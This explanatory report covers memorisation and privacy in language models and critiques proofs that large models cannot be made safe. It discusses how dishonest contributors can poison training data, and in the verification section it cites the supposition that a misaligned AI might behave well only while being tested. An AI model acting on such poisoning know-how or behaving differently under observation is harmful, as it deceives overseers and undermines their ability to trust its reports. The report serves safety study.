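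At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 252 billion bits. If each token takes 2.8 bits, which corresponds to Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, that is enough for 90 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training data. Storing them would leave no room for grammar or anything else. A novel of 100,000 tokens would take up only about a millionth of the capacity. A model can therefore hold many complete books, but only a small fraction of its training data.

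The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is uncertain for large models, since Morris and colleagues tested none with more than 1.5 billion weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in another family of transformers. All three found that capacity is proportional to the number of weights.

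### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a guarantee about any procedure that uses personal data. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let A be the training procedure. Then A is differentially private if, for every set T of possible outcomes,

P(A(S) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ T) + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can change the odds, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 2 and δ is negligible. If a model trained without your record would have a one-in-a-million chance of printing your phone number, a model trained on it has at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance.

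The table also shows what the guarantee means for someone who wants to know whether your record was in the data and initially puts the chance at 50%.

| ε | Largest change in probability | Highest confidence the person can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers are usually much less successful. But when ε is 8 or more, the formula alone guarantees very little privacy.

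Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing gradient descent, with a method that Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published for deep learning in 2016:

1. Calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for every example in a batch of B examples.
2. Clip it: if its length is more than a limit C, shrink it to C. No example can then pull the weights further than that.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to the total for each weight.
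4. Divide by B and update the weights as usual.

update = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise]

The noise hides whatever trace one example leaves after clipping, but it also hides useful information unless the batch is very large. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has about a billion weights and used a σ of 0.61. Across all the weights, that noise has a total length of about 19,000C. The gradients of 1,000 examples can add up to no more than 1,000C, so the noise would be at least about 19 times as large. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples.

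### What private training costs

VaultGemma was the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from 2019.

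| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) estimate in their post *VaultGemma* that training a model with differential privacy sets it back by roughly five years of progress. As Feldman's theory would predict, performance drops most on general knowledge, which depends on memorising particular facts.

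Private training also took a lot of computation. At that batch size, 100,000 training steps process about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data, whereas Google trained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion. Gemma 3 also learned by imitating a larger model, so privacy doesn't explain all of its lead.

In return, Google found no memorised text when it checked about a million training passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. But the guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people, so it weakens when information is repeated. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and for seven copies the permitted factor rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

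A private model can also make false claims about what it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims. On science topics, 39.5% of claims were correct for VaultGemma, which was trained privately, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, which was not. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was older than all the Wikipedia articles used in the test. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise added in private training spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones.

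They also trained the original small GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared 15 times in the whole run. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 900 times, and at 13 or below the model learned none. These thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs, because noise does more damage when there is little data. VaultGemma, for example, learned many facts at an ε of 2. But with noise, a fact still has to appear more often for a model to learn it, which is a serious problem for a hospital that wants a model to be both private and accurate.

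Feldman's theory also predicts that private training reduces accuracy more for groups with less data. In one example, two groups each have 5,000 subtypes and ten possible labels, but one has 50,000 training examples and the other has 10,000. Training with differential privacy at an ε of about 1.8 raises the error by at least 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov observed the same pattern in real models trained with differential privacy.

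No developer appears to have released a larger privately pretrained model since VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses it. Companies have shown more interest in private fine-tuning, which means training an ordinary model privately on a small set of sensitive records. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has done this with models of several billion weights. Private fine-tuning needs far less computation than private pretraining, but it protects only the added records, and the VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

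Private training may also give more protection than some companies need. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training defends against someone who holds the model's weights, while users of a commercial chatbot see only its answers. A company that never releases its weights might get enough protection by adding noise to the answers instead.

### Removing duplicates, filtering and unlearning

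Other measures are easier to apply but come with no guarantee. Removing duplicates from the training data works well against memorisation caused by repetition, but it doesn't protect a detail that appears only once. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often, with no loss of quality.

Filters can remove such details before training, as Google did with certain personal information in the data for Gemma 2 and VaultGemma. The result of Brown and colleagues depends on the learner being unable to distinguish which details matter. But people know in advance that a model doesn't need anyone's bank account number to write good English, so a filter can delete it without making the model less accurate. Filtering fails for information that identifies a person only in context, such as an unusual illness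 in a small town. Developers can also filter a model's answers, but a filter that blocks exact copies will let slightly altered ones through.

Unlearning tries to remove particular data from a finished model. Retraining without the data does this completely but takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Less demanding methods adjust the existing weights, and they often hide information without deleting it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found in 2024 that further training on other facts brought accuracy on the unlearned facts back to 88% of its original level. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a more promising design called memorisation sinks, which steers memorised text into particular neurons during training so that developers can remove it later. It can't help with existing models because it must be in place before training starts.

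### Whether a model contains its training data

European law gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to have it erased. Those rights extend to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority said that they don't, although a model's answers might. In December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, declined to accept this as a general rule and held that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case, and differential privacy and tests for memorised text can both serve as evidence.

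Courts in copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy, because they don't store the pictures. A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, because the models could reproduce them.

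The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court treated memorisation in the model as itself a reproduction, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also loses some detail. The judges heard about research on recovering training data. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The MP3 comparison is reasonable for the six songs in the case, which the model could reproduce closely. It would not fit a language model's whole training set if capacity is anywhere near 3.6 bits per weight.

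The EU's highest court may leave the question open for now. In November 2026 one of its advisers, Maciej Szpunar, held in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google that training a language model involves making reproductions (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). But he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

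### Who acted on the warning

| Date | Event | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Abadi's group publishes private training for deep learning | General concern about sensitive data |
| June 2019 | Feldman's theorem | Networks that fit even wrong labels, and private models that fail on unusual examples |
| December 2020 | Brown's proof, and Carlini's recovery of text from GPT-2 | Feldman's theorem, and earlier tests with planted secrets |
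| July 2021 | Lee's results on removing duplicates | Large amounts of repeated text in training sets |
| December 2024 | European Data Protection Board's opinion | A request from Ireland's data protection authority |
| September 2025 | VaultGemma | Recovery of training text from earlier models |
| November 2025 | Rulings on Stability AI and OpenAI | Lawsuits by rights holders |
| July 2026 | Ruling on Suno | Songs that closely resembled the originals |

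Developers, regulators and courts mostly responded to text recovered from models, not to the theorem. The VaultGemma report cites Carlini and others to justify private training, and doesn't cite Feldman or Brown. The Munich court needed proof that a particular model had reproduced particular songs, which a theorem about averages can't provide. The main privacy tool also predates the theorem by three years.

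The theory was more useful for predicting that privacy protection would reduce performance. In 2019 Feldman gave a good reason to doubt that better training could remove memorisation without such a loss, and six years later VaultGemma still lost the most in factual knowledge. But the theorem couldn't be used to predict the size of the loss for a real language model, because nobody knows how many subtypes text contains or how often each occurs.

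A company planning to train a model on customer emails could have used that prediction in 2020. A more advanced model is no less likely to memorise one-off details in the emails, and Carlini's results suggest that a larger one will memorise more of them. The company can delete the details before training, use private training and accept the loss of accuracy, or keep the emails in a database that the model searches only for users with permission to read them. Deleting a customer's record from a database is also much easier than removing it from a model's weights.

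## Proofs that large models cannot be made fully safe

A model that memorises its training data may memorise what dishonest people have put there. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) uses this danger and the risk of privacy leaks to argue that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure. Later papers claim that nobody can fully verify a powerful AI system. Several of the theorems are correct, but they support weaker conclusions than the papers draw.

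### What the argument assumes

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that good models need an enormous number of weights. Following Alan Turing, they start from the 10¹⁵ synapses of the human brain and calculate that human-level conversation takes 10¹³ weights even if only 1% of the synapses matter. That now looks much too high, since Llama 3 converses fluently with 70 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many. They also say that large models memorise all their training data. At the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 70 billion weights could store less than 1% of its training data.

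Such models also need more text than anyone can vet. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people each writing 300 words a day would produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expected training only on vetted text to greatly harm performance. Developers have since found that selecting text carefully makes training more efficient, though filtering for well-written pages doesn't establish who wrote them or why.

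The people who write this text differ widely. They complete "My name is" differently and disagree about who is the greatest tennis player. Some of what they write is private, and some of them are dishonest. Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Because honest contributions vary so much, a malicious one is hard to spot.

Gradient descent links these assumptions to known theorems because it repeatedly averages the weight changes computed from different people's data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that if nobody can estimate an average both accurately and securely, nobody can train a large model that way either.

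### Estimating an average when some people lie

Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from −1 to +1, and 10 of them are lying. Ninety people answer −1 and ten answer +1.

| Who is lying | Average of the honest answers |
|---|---|
| The 10 people who answered +1 | −1.00 |
| 10 of the 90 people who answered −1 | −0.78 |

The answers are identical in both cases, so no method can tell which average is right. The best compromise, −0.89, is wrong by 0.11 either way. In general, with f liars among N people, the worst-case error is at least

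f/(N − f) × Δ

where Δ is the greatest distance of any answer from the centre of the scale. If honest people nearly agree, liars have much less room. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that training can resist bad data when most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of similar data.

They also calculate that with one liar in a thousand and 10¹² weights, the squared error is at least 10⁶. But they let Δ grow with the square root of the number of weights, so Δ is a million here, and the minimum error of a thousand is 0.1% of Δ. That percentage would be the same for a model with 100 weights, so this theorem gives no reason to think that larger models are more vulnerable.

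The error that privacy adds does grow with a model's size. For a differentially private average of N people's vectors, each with d numbers, the squared error in the worst case is at least proportional to dΔ²/N², ignoring logarithms. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that N would have to be far larger than d, which is impossible when d is in the trillions. But relative to Δ, the error is proportional to √d/N, and by that standard a trillion weights require many more than a million contributors, rather than many more than a trillion. Developers can cope by training on very large batches, as they did for VaultGemma, but private training still takes more computation and produces a less accurate model.

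Privacy and resistance to bad data also interfere with each other. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound on the error of any algorithm that provides both, and part of that bound comes from the conflict between them. Noise that hides one person's contribution also makes honest contributions look less alike, so dishonest ones are harder to detect.

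The 2022 argument is weakest where it applies bounds on estimating averages to language models. A training method that works for every learning problem must be able to estimate an average, so the bounds do rule out a universal guarantee. But they don't show how a particular language model will behave. An error of 0.1% in the weight updates might have no visible effect, or it might teach the model something harmful, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

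### How size can help dishonest contributors

One of the 2022 paper's authors later found a stronger link between size and vulnerability. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied linear and logistic regression, simple models that base each prediction on one weighted sum. Suppose there are H honest training examples and P dishonest ones. The dishonest contributors can make training come to rest at any model they choose if the number of weights D satisfies

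D ≥ 169 × H²/P²

With 100 honest examples for every dishonest one, the danger starts at about 1.7 million weights. This holds even with two standard defences that limit the influence of any single example.

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other. Each honest example therefore pulls a model with D weights mostly in a direction of its own, and on average at most 12/√D of its pull goes in the direction the honest examples share. Dishonest contributors can make all their examples pull in the same direction, so in a model with a million weights, one of their examples can offset about 80 honest ones.

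In Hoang's experiments, two dishonest examples among 5,002 seriously damaged a linear model that used a different defence. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, with at most 1% bad data, error fell and then rose as the models grew.

Hoang has no proof for neural networks. An informal version of the argument multiplies the threshold by the number of possible labels. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one bad example per 100 good ones, this gives a threshold of roughly a billion weights, ignoring constants. Hoang suggests limiting models in highly adversarial settings to billions of weights, but calls the results far from conclusive and expects the true threshold for neural networks to be higher. Many open models with far more than a billion weights work well, but this doesn't show that they would withstand a determined attempt to corrupt their data.

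### Why a smooth fit needs a large model

Shrinking a model to protect it from bad training data could expose it to another failure, in which a tiny change to an input, such as a few altered pixels, completely changes the output. A smooth model avoids this because its output never changes much faster than its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting n noisy examples smoothly takes about nd weights, where d is the number of dimensions of each input. A rough fit takes only about n. In between, ignoring constants and logarithms,

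L ≥ √(nd/p)

where p is the number of weights and L is the model's steepness, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For a million examples with 100 dimensions:

| Weights | Minimum steepness |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 |
| 4 million | 5 |
| 25 million | 2 |
| 100 million | 1 |

The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that one of them fits:

1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. The chance that a given function of steepness L fits n random yes-or-no labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
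2. A model with p weights can represent about e^p functions that differ noticeably.
3. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on slightly altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at 3 million. The law predicts that between 1 and 10 million weights are needed, depending on how many dimensions the images effectively have. For ImageNet, it predicts 10 to 100 billion, about a hundred times as many as in the networks then trained to handle such alterations. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

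The law applies to models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels justifies, so a developer can avoid it by stopping training earlier. It also assumes the inputs are spread out in a particular way. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for other kinds of data, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. However, *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law to the loss functions commonly used for classification.

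The law gives only the minimum size for a smooth fit, so a large model can still be rough. But the law means that limiting a model's size, which might protect it from dishonest contributors, could prevent it from resisting small changes to its inputs.

### The cost of verifying a model's behaviour

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims five independent proofs that machine learning can't produce safe, highly capable AI. The most solid one concerns verification. For any logical formula with true-or-false variables, one can build a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. Checking that is coNP-complete, which means that one bad input proves the system unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs,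 more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The proof covers only error rates below 2^(−m), the share of a single combination among the 2^m possible inputs. Yao applies it to a tolerance of one failure in a billion, which is below 2^(−m) only if m is at most 29. Such a system has at most 537 million possible inputs, and a computer could check them all. The proof does not cover this tolerance for larger systems.

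If a system goes through about three billion random trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a billion, regardless of how many possible inputs it has. At 1,000 decisions a second, that takes about five weeks. But the tests have to resemble real use, and Yao argues that for advanced AI they may not. A capable system pursuing the wrong goal would look for the rare situations that tests miss, and might behave well only while people were testing it. This is a good reason not to rely on random tests alone, but it is a claim about how AI will behave and doesn't follow from the theorem.

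Some of the other proofs contain mistakes:

- Yao claims that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so that training would never find one. But by the paper's own assumptions, slightly changing the weights only slightly changes the safety margin. A network with some margin to spare therefore has safe neighbours, and together they occupy a positive volume. In the paper's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.
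- The proof that these results carry over to looser tolerances treats every system that meets a loose tolerance as also meeting a stricter one. This is like assuming that everyone who arrives within five minutes arrives within one.
- A hidden trap that is supposed to make verification infeasible goes off on about half of all inputs. Twenty random tests would miss it about once in a million times.

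*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a sounder limit. A gatekeeper might read programs written by an AI and decide which may run. One such program could look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Watching programs run will eventually expose every violation of such a ban, but no set of checkable rules can certify every safe program.

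A gatekeeper can admit only programs that come with a proof of safety, though this means refusing some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly accepts that restricted systems may be easy to verify, but doubts that any general procedure could certify AI for open-ended use. It adds that monitoring is not an easy substitute, citing a study in which detectors of malicious instructions did little better than chance when attackers manipulated the context.

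### From unlisted failures to "no safety-critical AI"

Yao's broadest claim doesn't depend on these proofs. It runs as follows:

1. People use machine learning because nobody can write down all the rules for a task.
2. So nobody can list all the ways in which the system might fail.
3. Safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of possible failures.
4. So no AI system can be safety-critical.

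Step 3 is wrong. Engineers look for the failures they can foresee, estimate how likely they are, and add protection against those they have missed. Yao says commercial aviation reached a failure rate of about one in a million after a century of learning from fatal crashes. That learning would have been unnecessary if anyone had listed all the failures in advance. Yao also models public risk tolerance with a standard curve that sets an acceptable frequency for accidents of each size, so the model too allows some risk.

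Aviation authorities typically require that an aircraft system fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flight. Yao applies a similar figure to decisions instead of hours, allowing one failure per billion decisions. At that rate, an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days, and Yao counts every failure as a catastrophe.

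Engineers can also contain failures they can't list. Suppose an AI system chooses insulin doses, and a small separate program blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers can verify that program completely without knowing why the AI might choose too high a dose. They would need another safeguard, such as a glucose alarm, against doses that are too small. Yao's argument is stronger for harms like manipulation, where nobody can write an equally simple limit. For those, a developer has to restrict what the system may do or accept a risk that is hard to measure. Yao's paper recommends a similar choice, but includes a third option of new methods that make systems safe by construction.

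### Limits as design specifications

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) treats impossibility results as engineering tools. Guo counts a result as a design specification if engineers can calculate in advance where the limit lies, know how much performance they lose by crossing it, and have a rule for what to do instead. The thesis lists sixteen such results.

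A simple proof concerns systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer. If retrieval succeeds 90% of the time and writing 80%, the system succeeds 72% of the time. It would also score 72% if the two figures were swapped, so a single score can't show which stage needs work. Guo's rule is to use at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

The main example estimates how many dependent reasoning steps a transformer can take before its accuracy collapses:

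horizon ≈ 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(width)

A network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has a horizon of 2.74 × 3.47 × 2.88, or about 27 steps. The design rule is then:

| Length of the task | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 27 steps | Let the model write out its reasoning |
| 28 to 54 steps | Add repeated checks |
| More than 54 steps | Hand the work to an external program |

Guo applies this to an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation in 12 steps. That is within the horizon, but with a 3% chance of error at each step, 31% of the answers would contain a mistake. Repeated checks should reduce this to 3.2%, which matches a calculation where three independent attempts vote on each step and two of them are wrong about 0.27% of the time. Guo measured 4.7%, because the attempts tend to make the same mistakes.

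The calculation for the checks is more trustworthy than the formula for the horizon. Guo proves an upper bound under a condition on the type of task, but the figure of 2.74 comes from fitting results for 12 models. For networks of any plausible size, the formula gives a few dozen steps. Yet Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could keep a running total over 2,176 numbers when it wrote out its reasoning. Either that task falls outside Guo's condition or the formula doesn't hold for newer models. A designer who trusted the formula would send some work to external programs unnecessarily, which is a fairly minor mistake when such a program exists.

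The bound for lying contributors can also guide design. In the example with 100 people, verifying identities well enough to cut the number of liars from ten to one would lower the minimum error from 0.11 to 0.01. Limiting how far any one contribution can move the average would also reduce the minimum error, but it would ignore some honest but unusual answers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend better ways to certify who supplies data, which would reduce f in their formula.

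### Whether anyone uses these results

No developer or regulator appears to have based a release decision or a legal requirement on any of these theorems. Guo tested the compliance assistant on a collection of regulatory documents but didn't deploy it to regulated users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues asked regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers prove otherwise, and called for a moratorium on large-scale deployment, but neither happened. They wrote in a footnote that Google's approval process, which applied because one author also worked there, had long delayed the paper.

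The US National Institute of Standards and Technology discusses theoretical limits on robustness in its 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning, but the guide is voluntary and sets no thresholds based on those limits. The EU's AI Act follows ordinary safety engineering by requiring providers of high-risk systems to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including corrupted training data, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. That requirement would make sense without any impossibility theorem, but the theorems support it by showing that zero risk is an unrealistic demand for a general-purpose system.

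### The risk of fatalism

Worst-case proofs could do harm if people conclude from them that safety work is pointless, or if a company uses them to excuse a failure it could have prevented. Yao's paper encourages the view that safety work is pointless when it describes five barriers that are each enough to make alignment impossible. Someone who believed that might see no reason to prefer a careful developer to a careless one.

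But even if a proof shows that no method works in every case, some methods can still work better than others. Pérez-Acle rejects the conclusion that gatekeeping is hopeless and describes what a gatekeeper can guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use their bounds to argue for more security research and independent certification. A company that blames a theorem for a failure should have to show that the theorem applies. For example, if a model repeats a lie that one person posted on one website, the company would have to explain why it didn't limit the influence of a single source.
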